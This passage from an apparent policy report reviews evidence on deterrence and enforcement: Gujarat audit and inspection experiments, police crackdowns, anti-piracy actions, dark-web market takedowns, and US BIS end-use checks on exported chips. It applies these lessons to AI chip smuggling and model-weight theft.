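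- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The existing audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the cost of a proper one, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while backchecks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

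| | Auditors' readings | Backcheck readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed system, so differences between auditors don't explain the result. The plants under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

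The particle readings show why the auditor's incentives can matter more than the number of visits. If 59 per cent of plants exceeded the limit and auditors reported only 7 per cent, the audits exposed at most about one violation in eight. A second audit under the same incentives would probably have produced another false reading, whereas honest reports from the existing visits could have exposed about eight times as many violations. In Becker's terms, the reform raised the chance of punishment mainly by making each visit more likely to expose a violation.

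Honest reports are also useful only if the regulator acts on them, as Gujarat's did. In the year before the study, it cut off utilities at least once to about 10 per cent of the plants, and it kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of central payment. Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes depend on each other. An auditor paid a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked his readings, and one whose readings are checked still has a reason to seek a reputation for leniency if he depends on plants to hire him.

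The reform also did not reduce the share of plants that avoided audits. Each year about 30 per cent of plants in the reformed group submitted no report, similar to the share in the other group. A front company set up for one shipment could avoid an audit even more easily by closing before the auditor arrived.

Established data centres are a much better match for Gujarat's factories. Under the rule of November 2026, exporters rely on data centres to check who owns their customers, and an operator loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away. If the operator also picks and pays the firm that reviews those checks, the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat. A government could instead assign reviewers at random, pay them from a levy on the industry and repeat a fifth of their work itself. Proposals for accredited export auditors would have to specify who chooses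 and pays them, because audits can be compromised, as they were in the case over servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro.

An AI company that hires its own security auditors creates a similar conflict of interest, and paying them from an independent source could make their reports more honest. It would be harder to confirm that the weights were safer as a result. In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's figures by measuring the same chimney ten days later. A second security team can repeat an attempt to break into a company's systems, but it can't establish that nobody copied the weights before it arrived.

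### Doubling the number of inspections

The same researchers tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat at about the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator doubled its inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials.

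In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator's inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants as the others, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But these plants complied only slightly more than the others. The audit reform, under the same regulator, had measurably reduced pollution. The two experiments used different samples and measures, so their effects are not exactly comparable, but the contrast is hard to explain if more visits are enough.

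Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about each plant's pollution.

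*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper, reaches a similar conclusion about American workplace-safety inspections. It estimates that inspectors could avert 66 per cent more injuries at the sites they visit, at no extra cost, by going where a statistical model predicts the greatest benefit. Like the threefold difference in Gujarat, this figure comes from a simulation, and neither agency had actually changed its targeting in the way the model assumed.

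These results are compatible with the theoretical case for random visits, because Varas and colleagues studied when to inspect a given firm, while the Gujarat result concerns which firms to inspect. BIS could use evidence to choose firms and still keep the inspection dates unpredictable.

Good targeting requires some knowledge of the target, however. Gujarat's regulator had years of records on factories that stayed in one place, while BIS knows much less about a new distributor. The monthly reports that suppliers must now send BIS won't fill this gap, because they cover recipients with an American headquarters or parent company. Random checks on new buyers would therefore still be useful, mainly to learn which warning signs predict diversion.

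### How long the effect of a crackdown lasts

The Gujarat and Indonesian experiments don't show how quickly people return to an offence once they know the inspectors have gone. Criminologists have studied this in police crackdowns. Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies in 1990 and recommended following public crackdowns with secret "backdowns". He defined a crackdown as a sudden increase in police presence, penalties or threats of arrest, aimed at one offence everywhere or at all offences in one place. Typical targets in the 1980s included drink-driving, drug markets and illegal parking.

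Offending fell at first in 15 of the 18 cases, and two of those cases showed a long-term effect. In most of the longer crackdowns, the effect began to fade after a short time, sometimes even though the police stayed or the penalties rose. But in five cases deterrence continued well after the crackdown ended, and in two cases this lingering effect lasted longer than the crackdown had.

Sherman concluded that the police should keep crackdowns short and rotate them. If the deterrent effect fades while officers are still present and partly survives their departure, a long stay wastes their time. They could build up residual deterrence in several places at once by moving on early. The review is weak evidence for this because the cases were not experiments. Police often begin a crackdown when an offence is unusually common, so some of the fall in offending might have happened anyway. Sherman proposed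 a randomised trial to test the idea.

Several later trials randomised police patrols at "hot spots", small places with a lot of crime. In Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their presence at 55 of 110 hot spots for a year. *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* reports that this reduced calls about crime by a modest 6 to 13 per cent.

Ariel, Sherman and Newton (2020) tested short, repeated police visits on the London Underground, at 57 platforms randomly selected from the 115 with the most crime. For six months, officers visited each of the 57 for 15 minutes at a time, four times a day, four days a week. Calls to the police fell by 21 per cent relative to the other 58 platforms, and 97 per cent of the reduction came when no officer was present.

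That last figure is less surprising than it sounds, because officers spent only about four hours a week on each platform and were absent for almost 98 per cent of the week. The effect was apparently about as strong between visits as during them. It also extended to days without patrols, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations. Ariel and colleagues found no evidence that the crime had moved nearby.

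The most direct test of how residual deterrence fades took place in Perth, Australia. Barnes, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, studied 15 hot spots for 248 days and randomly chose each day which ones would get a targeted patrol. By chance, some went up to 20 days in a row without one, so the researchers could track what happened as the gap between patrols grew.

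The effect lasted four days and then ended suddenly. Offences then became 66 per cent more frequent than on patrol days, and an index that weights offences by their seriousness rose by 395 per cent. The exact size of the jump is uncertain, because a few serious crimes can move such an index a lot and long gaps between patrols were rarer than short ones. The London result fits a limit of about four days, because the patrols there left gaps of no more than three days if they kept to the same days each week.

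The four-day figure can't tell us how long deterrence would last among chip smugglers. A street thief can decide within minutes and can see whether police are nearby. A smuggler may need weeks to set up a company, place an order and arrange freight, and may learn of a raid only from the news, so a raid could deter smugglers for longer. But an agency that visits each distributor once a year needs deterrence to last most of the year, and the trials give no reason to expect that.

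Rotating among countries would also encourage smugglers to buy elsewhere, and researchers who looked for displacement only nearby, as in London, would miss it. Rotating among distributors within one country would be safer, as long as BIS kept the order secret and continued some visits elsewhere.

When crime resumed in Perth on the fifth day, the police could return on the sixth and reduce it again, but a later crackdown could not undo the theft of model weights copied in the meantime.

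## What lawsuits, raids and shutdowns did to piracy and illicit online markets

Films and songs, like model weights, are files that people can copy perfectly, and copyright has the longest record of enforcement against such copying. Since about 2000, record companies, film studios and governments have sued users, passed new laws, raided pirate sites and made internet providers block them.

Researchers in Indonesia and Gujarat chose targets at random, but nobody did so for these lawsuits, raids and shutdowns. Economists have instead compared a country or group that enforcement affected with one that it didn't, subtracting the change in the second from the change in the first over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if the two would have moved in parallel without the enforcement. Researchers can check only whether they did so beforehand.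 Most of the studies count lawful sales or website visits, and none counts how many copies exist, which is what matters most for weights.

### Suing and warning users

In June 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America announced it would sue individuals who shared music. InternetNews' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported that the file-sharing programs Morpheus and iMesh lost 15 and 16 per cent of their visitors, respectively, in the week ending 6 July. Those figures have no comparison group, and the week included a public holiday.

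In a more careful study from 2006, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked the behaviour of more than 2,000 file sharers (summarised in Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*). The lawsuits reduced the amount of pirated music on offer, but a lot of it remained available, because a song stays available as long as one person shares it.

From 1 April 2009, a Swedish law based on the European directive IPRED let copyright owners request the personal details of suspected infringers. Netnod, which runs exchange points where Swedish networks connect, reported a significant fall in traffic a day after the law took effect, according to TorrentFreak (2014). Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. They found that the law reduced internet traffic by 16 per cent and increased music sales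 by 36 per cent over the first six months, but that the effects almost disappeared after that.

The law may not be the only cause of the change in sales. Later in April 2009, a Swedish court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay, then the best-known index of pirated files. *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy* (Beard, 2009) quoted a record industry spokesman who credited both the law and the verdict. Comparing Sweden with Norway and Finland can't separate the effects of the law and the verdict, because both happened in Sweden. But the initial fall in traffic came more than two weeks before the verdict, so the law probably caused at least that fall.

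The threat also worked better for some products than for others. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

In 2009 France passed a law, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it, that threatened to suspend the internet accounts of repeat infringers. An account holder would get an email for a first infringement and a registered letter for a second. After a third within a year, the agency could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the account for up to a month. Danaher and colleagues compared weekly iTunes sales by the four largest record companies in France with those in Britain, Italy, Spain, Germany and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the same path as the others until March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and Google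 searches for "HADOPI" jumped. Over the next two years, French sales averaged 22 to 25 per cent more than would be expected from sales in the other countries.

Punishment cannot have caused that increase, because the agency had not penalised anyone by the end of the study. The law took effect in October 2009, and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010. If the law caused the increase, people were responding to publicity about a risk that did not yet exist, which is similar to Sherman's account of a crackdown as a bluff.

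Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012) attributed the extra sales to the spread of iPhones in France rather than to the law. Danaher, Smith and Telang replied in *Did HADOPI Cause an Increase in iTunes Music Sales in France?* that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in the comparison countries. It had grown fastest in Spain, where iTunes sales did not rise unusually. They also estimated that French sales of rap and hip hop, the most pirated genres, rose by 30 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for rock and pop and 7 per cent for classical, folk, jazz and Christian music. A boom in iPhones would not obviously produce that order, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the genres differed.

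The gain was also small compared with the whole market. Digital sales made up about a fifth of French music sales in 2011, so a 22.5 per cent increase would have added roughly 4 per cent to the total if disc sales did not change. Danaher and colleagues estimated the extra iTunes revenue at €13.8 million a year for the whole industry, while the agency cost about €12 million to run, according to press reports.

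It isn't clear why the effect lasted longer in France than in Sweden. Danaher and colleagues later described Swedish enforcement as lax after the first six months. The French agency sent its first warnings a year and a half after the publicity began and a second round in spring 2011, so users had some reason to keep believing the threat. The agency was also running an education campaign, and the study could not separate its effect from that of the threat. The gap between France and the other countries appeared to narrow towards the end of the study period, though not by enough to rule out chance.

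### Closing a site that holds the files

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site where people store files and share links to them. It held 25 petabytes of data, much of it pirated films, and at one time accounted for 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department seized its servers and charged its operators. Within three days users could no longer access the files.

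For *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) obtained weekly figures from three large film studios for digital purchases and rentals in 12 countries. The Megaupload shutdown affected all 12 at once, which left no unaffected country for comparison, so they compared countries by how widely the site had been used. In December 2011, about 17 per cent of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with fewer than 2 per cent in the United States. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular.

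After Megaupload was shut down, digital film purchases rose more in countries where more people had used the site. Each extra percentage point of prior use was associated with an extra 2.5 to 3.3 per cent in purchases, though much of this relationship depended on France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico. The pattern did not appear in the same weeks of the following year. Danaher and Smith estimated that the shutdown increased the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the 18 weeks they observed. They saw no clear sign of the effect fading in that time but could not say what happened later.

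Few of Megaupload's users became paying customers of these studios. At the top of the estimated range, people made about 66,000 extra purchases and rentals a week, or 1.2 million over the 18 weeks. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in the 12 countries in December 2011, so 1.2 million transactions is one for every 20 visitors. The figures don't include DVDs or films from other studios, which other users may have bought.

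A 2017 study by Peukert and colleagues found that the shutdown increased box office revenue for widely released films and reduced it for small ones, probably because people who watched pirated copies of small films had been recommending them to others. An early version of the study covered 1,344 films in 49 countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Research*, it estimated that the shutdown reduced overall revenue, though the effect was not always statistically significant.

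The Megaupload case also affected other suppliers. Within days, two competing cyberlockers, Filesonic and Fileserve, restricted each file to the person who had uploaded it, which made them useless for piracy. Other competitors later did the same. These businesses had known owners, revenue and a lawful use they could continue to serve, so their response fits Becker's account of deterrence. An established chip distributor has similar reasons to be careful after a competitor's conviction.

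### Closing a site that only lists links

The German streaming site kino.to listed at least 1.3 million links to films and television episodes, and other companies' cyberlockers hosted nearly all of the files. Police seized the site without warning on 8 June 2011 and arrested 13 people. Courts later sent six of its managers to prison, one of them for four and a half years.

*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) covers every web page that 20,000 people visited in 2011, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Almost nobody outside Germany used kino.to, so the other three countries made a good comparison group. Kino.to had received 79 per cent of visits to pirate streaming sites in the German sample. After the shutdown, its former users reduced their visits to such sites by only 27 per cent, because most of them moved to other sites. The reduction was largest in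 the first five weeks, then part of the lost traffic returned. Among all Germans in the sample, piracy fell by 4.5 per cent, and visits to lawful film services, cinema websites and Amazon's DVD pages did not measurably change.

Replacements appeared quickly. By the second half of 2011, a new site called kinoX.to and an older competitor, movie2k.to, each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. To remove as much traffic again, police would have had to find and close several sites instead of one.

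News coverage may even have drawn new users to pirate sites. People who had never used kino.to but read an article about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 per cent. The increase came mainly after articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. This result rests on only 100 people, who chose what to read, and people already thinking of trying a pirate site would be more likely to click on such an article. Still, it is a reason to doubt that publicity always deters piracy. News of a threat to users apparently reduced piracy in France, but much of the German coverage named other sites that readers could use.

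It was easy to replace kino.to because the films were still online and a successor needed only a new list of links. Replacing Megaupload meant uploading 25 petabytes again, which would take more than six years at one gigabit per second. A stolen model would be far easier to restore than Megaupload, since anyone who had kept a copy of the one-terabyte file in the earlier example could put it back online the same day.

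### Blocking one site or many

A court can also order internet providers to block a site, usually by refusing to connect customers who type its address. The site stays online, and people can still reach it through a copy at another address or through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Poort and colleagues (2014) found that blocking The Pirate Bay in the Netherlands produced no lasting fall in piracy there.

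Britain blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and a further 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses these three rounds to test whether the number of sites blocked matters. It draws on browsing data from a large panel of British internet users for about three months on either side of each round. Because the blocks applied to everyone, it compares heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

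| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | The Pirate Bay | 19 sites | 53 sites |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up at torrent sites | Down at cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | Down |
| Visits to lawful subscription sites by affected users | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

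After the first block, heavy users of The Pirate Bay switched to other torrent sites, where people find files to download from each other's computers, or used VPNs. Later rounds of blocking worked better. Danaher and colleagues estimated that the 2014 blocks brought lawful services 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers a month across Great Britain. The increase in lawful viewing after the 2013 blocks is less certain, because the data grouped users into only ten sets and the most cautious statistical test gave a p-value of 0.08.

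Blocking many sites seems to have worked by making piracy more trouble, as Danaher and colleagues concluded. A viewer who had lost several familiar sites at once had to find a new one, learn to use it and hope that it contained no malicious software, and some preferred to pay for Netflix. The blocks probably didn't work by frightening people, because that should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site. In 2013, visits to cyberlockers fell, and several of the blocked sites were lists of links to cyberlockers, but visits to torrent sites did not fall.

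This explanation could also account for the difference between kino.to and Megaupload, but lawful services were changing at the same time. In 2011 Germans could not subscribe to a flat-rate streaming service like those already popular in the United States. Netflix reached Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and was much better established by the time of the later blocks. Some of the improvement between 2012 and 2013 may therefore have come from a better lawful alternative. Comparing heavy and light users within each round can't rule this out, because it doesn't show how people would have responded with the choices available a year earlier.

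None of the three rounds shows what happened after three months. As with the police patrols in Perth, a gap in the observations could hide when the old behaviour returned.

Much of this research has links to the industries that want more enforcement. The four record companies supplied the data for the French study, and their international trade body, the IFPI, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. The film studios supplied the sales figures for the Megaupload study. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018), an earlier version of the British study, discloses that the team's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and states that nobody outside the team had oversight or editorial control. Danaher told the news site TorrentFreak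 that once he receives studio data through the centre, he is guaranteed the right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

The team's report that the Pirate Bay block failed somewhat supports this. But that finding also partly suits the studios, because it is an argument for blocking more sites. Other researchers found more discouraging results for kino.to and the Dutch block, but they also studied weaker interventions, so the difference need not be due to funding.

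One of the enforcement efforts that Danaher and colleagues reviewed was close to continuous. Reimers (2016) studied a private company that kept searching for pirated e-books, made websites remove them and had search engines drop the links. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15 per cent. The company never had to find every copy, because it was enough to make the pirated book harder to find than the lawful one. (Developers have sent similar takedown notices for leaked weights.)

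### Raids on pirate suppliers

The Pirate Bay survived two police raids. Swedish police took its servers on 31 May 2006, but the site was back within days. The prison sentences of 2009 did not close it either. Police raided it again in December 2014, and it stayed offline for about seven weeks, while copies of its index appeared at other addresses. The site was easy to restore because it held only pointers to files on its users' computers. In 2012 someone compressed its whole list of links into a file of about 90 megabytes, small enough to email in a few pieces.

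Factories that press discs are harder to replace, since production lines are expensive and officers can find and seize them. In the mid-1990s the United States threatened China with trade sanctions over pirated compact discs, and Chinese authorities raided and closed factories in Guangdong and elsewhere. Pirates then moved much of their production to Hong Kong and Macau.

The political scientist Andrew Mertha studied why such campaigns did not have more lasting effects. In *The Politics of Piracy* (2005), he found that American pressure on Beijing could change laws and start campaigns but had little influence on daily enforcement in the provinces. Local officials acted more consistently against counterfeit brands than against pirated discs. Two local agencies competed for trademark cases, and investigators hired by foreign companies brought those agencies evidence. The copyright agency was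 small and weak.

Martin Dimitrov, in *Piracy and the State* (2009), distinguished the volume of enforcement from its quality. China carried out a great many raids, but they came in campaigns, usually in response to political pressure, and sellers could expect officers to lose interest when a campaign ended. Dimitrov argued that foreign pressure mostly increased the number of raids without making enforcement more consistent or predictable. He was also more sceptical than Mertha about giving several agencies the same job, because each can leave the work to another. The two views are compatible if competition between agencies produces more raids but does not make anyone responsible for the result. An export control agency that reports how many sites it visited, rather than how many chips it accounted for, could make more visits without reducing diversion.

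### Takedowns of illicit online markets

Dark-web markets for drugs and hacking services, which people reach through software that hides their location, are a better comparison for smuggling. Buyers and sellers there know they are breaking the law, and they have to trust strangers.

In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other drug markets at once in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) tracked the surviving markets before and after the operation. Many dealers retired shortly afterwards, but prices did not rise, and trade recovered as the remaining participants moved to other markets. If the operation had caused a lasting shortage or made dealing seem much riskier, dealers would probably have charged more.

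Operation Bayonet, in 2017, aimed to damage trust as well as close sites. Dutch police secretly took control of the Hansa market in June and ran it for 27 days. Meanwhile, American authorities closed the largest market, AlphaBay, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police were collecting their messages and addresses. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) looked for the displaced sellers on Dream Market, the main surviving alternative. Sellers from AlphaBay had mostly moved there under their old names. Sellers from Hansa were more likely to change their names and encryption keys, or did not reappear.

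Buyers on these markets choose sellers by their record of past sales, which a seller loses by taking a new name. The Hansa operation therefore hurt even sellers whom the police never identified. Brokers who find chips for Chinese buyers also depend on reputation, and an agency that ran a false brokerage for a few months might make buyers suspicious of real ones. This tactic would not work against an intelligence service that steals weights for its own use, because it doesn't need a market.

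The evidence on booters comes closest to a test of different kinds of enforcement against the same offence. Booters are websites that charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood a target of the customer's choice with traffic until it goes offline. Collier and colleagues (2019) compared the timing of police actions with five years of attack data. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. When a popular hacking forum removed the section where booters advertised, attacks worldwide stayed lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booters and charged several people, and attacks then fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

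Britain's National Crime Agency took a cheaper approach for about six months from December 2017, buying search advertisements that told young people looking for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets continued to rise. Many customers were teenagers who may not have known the law before they saw the advertisements. A similar campaign would probably do less to deter a company that has set up a false end user for a shipment of servers, because the company already knows that the sale is illegal.

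### Where the comparison with piracy fails

Film studios can count enforcement as a success if it gets a modest share of casual users to start paying, but the owner of model weights needs to stop every capable thief. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of stealing a model in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 63 per cent. If enforcement persuades 27 of them to give up, the same percentage as the fall in piracy among former kino.to users, the chance is still 52 per cent. It falls below 10 per cent only if at least 90 give up, and the last ten are likely to be the most skilled or the best protected.

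The evidence also concerns files that were already public, so it shows how enforcement affects the use of copies after a leak, not whether it prevents the first leak. The piracy studies become more relevant once weights have leaked, because casual users might prefer a lawful service to an unreliable download that needs expensive hardware. But a person who wants a model without its safeguards has no lawful service to switch to, and making copies harder to find does not affect a foreign government that already has the file.

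Chip controls are closer to site blocking in one respect, because they can close one supply route or several at once. Closing a single distributor is like blocking The Pirate Bay, since customers can go to the next one. When BIS required licences in five more countries on the same day in November 2026, that was more like blocking 19 sites, because it removed several familiar routes together. Chinese companies also have some lawful alternatives, such as licensed chips and rented computing power below the new threshold. These could reduce demand for smuggled chips, as Netflix may have reduced demand for pirated films. But a company that wants a thousand servers can pay somebody to search for months, so it is probably less likely to give up than a viewer looking for a film.

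## What inspections of exported chips have found and missed

Officials can count exported servers in person, which they can't do with copies of a digital file. BIS does this through end-use checks, its main way of learning whether exported goods are still where the buyer said they would be. Much of the public evidence on these checks comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), released in May, examined checks meant to keep goods from Russia and Belarus. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), released in June, dealt with China and Hong Kong. Neither audit gives separate results for AI chips, so evidence of what happened to them has to come from individual cases.

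### The steps of a check

A check has five steps:

1. *Selection.* An export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for exports that look risky. A supervisor approves the choice.
2. *Scheduling.* The specialist tells the foreign government, the buyer or both that a check is coming. An export control officer, who is a BIS official stationed abroad, arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government.
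3. *Visit.* The officer goes to the place where the goods should be, looks for them, collects evidence and recommends a rating.
4. *Rating.* The supervisor makes the final decision. "Favourable" means that the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow. "Unfavourable" means that there are signs of a breach, for example that the goods have gone to someone else. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had no office at its stated address.
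5. *Follow-up.* After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist adds the parties to an internal watch list. An unfavourable rating also requires an investigative lead, which may grow into a case. An unverified one may put the company on the Unverified List, a public warning to exporters.

Scheduling inspections in advance gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. BIS can't easily avoid this, because its officers have no police powers abroad and usually need the host government's consent to inspect.

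The watch list also misses sales that need no export licence, because BIS uses it to flag parties for extra scrutiny when someone applies for a licence. Until November 2026, exporters needed no licence to sell controlled chips to most buyers in Singapore or Malaysia.

### How BIS chooses what to inspect

Eight specialists selected the checks related to Russia and Belarus from October 2021 to September 2023. BIS issues a targeting strategy every year, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that most of the eight did not know about it or did not use it. One specialist searched for exports up to a year old, and another went back five years. A visit five years after delivery could still expose a diversion, but AI chips would have lost most of their value by then.

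None of the specialists had carried out a risk assessment or recorded why they picked one shipment over another. BIS therefore can't tell which warning signs pointed to real violations. The specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, using search filters and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack. The inspector general had also reported inconsistent selection in 2020, and BIS responded with guides that explained only how to enter data.

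The 676 checks had these results:

| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 | 2 | 29 |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 | 36 | 65 |

Officers found signs of a breach in only 38 of the 676 checks, or 5.6 per cent, and another 94 checks were inconclusive. BIS counted both groups as results other than favourable, and argued that their combined share, almost 20 per cent, proved the checks were effective.

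From 2022 to 2023, the number of BIS checks almost tripled and the share with unfavourable results rose from 1 to 7 per cent. If specialists had already been picking the most suspicious shipments in 2022, the extra checks in 2023 should have found fewer violations per visit. Perhaps the specialists got better at choosing, or perhaps diversion to Russia became more common as the war went on. Neither year's figures show how many violators BIS missed, because it visited only the buyers it had chosen.

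A visit also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Specialists opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to a watch-list entry, and 19 did so only after the auditors asked about them. The slowest entry took 706 days. In one case, a company did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but the specialist never nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover. Harrington argues that an agency with weak fines can compensate by watching past violators more closely, but that requires a complete and up-to-date list of violators, which BIS did not have.

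The ratings may be less reliable than they look. The auditors examined 157 files and found that 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's report of the trip. Supervisors had sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers the officer brought back.

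Cases that go further move slowly. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus during the period under review and had closed seven of them. An investigation generally takes four to five years, about as long as an AI chip stays useful.

### Checks on exports to China and Hong Kong

The June audit compares the number of post-shipment verifications with the number of exports:

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications |
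|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 |

That is one verification for about every 14,600 exports, but the ratio doesn't measure a smuggler's risk of a visit, because the exports include many goods that BIS has no authority over and many others that raise no security concern. BIS objected to a similar ratio in the May audit for this reason, citing farm products as an example. BIS also chooses which shipments to check, so a shipment of advanced chips is far more likely to get a visit than a shipment of soybeans.

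The figures also leave out the countries through which most chips are smuggled. Smugglers usually declare Nvidia servers bound for Shenzhen as exports to Malaysia or Singapore, so the servers do not count as exports to China, and any check on them takes place in South-East Asia. BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks of both types worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but the audits don't show how many involved AI chips. Inspectors visited at least two of the largest buyers in South-East Asia. The chance of a visit may therefore be quite high for a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers, but very low for one that buys only twenty servers.

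The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General was more concerned with what happened after BIS approved a check. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's records months or years later, including 23 that officers had never carried out. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total, and BIS had the auditors black out what they were.

The remaining 76 checks had passed their deadlines. Specialists are supposed to send a favourable result to their supervisor within ten days and any other result within five, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, five checks that should have produced an investigative lead did not, and in 13 cases the specialist failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. The BIS case management system can't send reminders, so a supervisor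 has to open the records one at a time to find overdue checks.

BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the overall finding that it had not taken adequate action on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. This is a reasonable objection to the wording, but it has little bearing on diversion, because the checks are the main way BIS confirms that goods have stayed with the declared buyer.

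BIS missed 23 of 642 checks, or under 4 per cent. A buyer in China would not have known which checks BIS had forgotten, so this probably did little harm to deterrence at the time. The lapses matter more now that the audit is public, because buyers can read that an unanswered request or a failed visit may have no consequences for a year or more.

### Eleven officers

BIS told the auditors in March 2026 that it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten foreign locations during fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It had opened three of those posts in 2022. Two agents based in the United States travelled to countries that the officers did not cover. If the 11 officers had done all 2,988 checks themselves, each would have made about 135 a year, in addition to travel, paperwork and negotiations with host governments.

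Congress has since given BIS money to hire more officers for places where coverage is thin. The inspector general asked BIS to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a numerical target would make officers rush visits to meet it. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks in its performance plan.

Evidence from Gujarat supports BIS's point about targets. Doubling the number of factory inspections there barely improved compliance, while making inspections more honest reduced pollution. But BIS has not measured whether its visits reduce diversion, so it can't show that thorough visits are a better use of its officers' time than more frequent ones.

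### Why checks rose in 2023

Verifications on exports to China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023. A new policy is one possible cause. China's government has to consent to checks on its territory and had often delayed them. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would put a company on the Unverified List if the company's government prevented a check for 60 days, and that it could move the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. A Chinese company that had done nothing wrong could lose its American suppliers because its government refused a check, so companies had a reason to press officials to let the inspectors in.

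The timing fits, since BIS announced the policy in the first week of fiscal year 2023. However, several other things changed in the same year:

- China lifted its pandemic restrictions on travel in the winter of 2022–23.
- BIS had just opened its three new posts abroad.
- The invasion of Ukraine had made BIS look much harder for goods on their way to Russia. Some of those goods passed through Hong Kong, so a check could count towards both the Russian and the Chinese totals.

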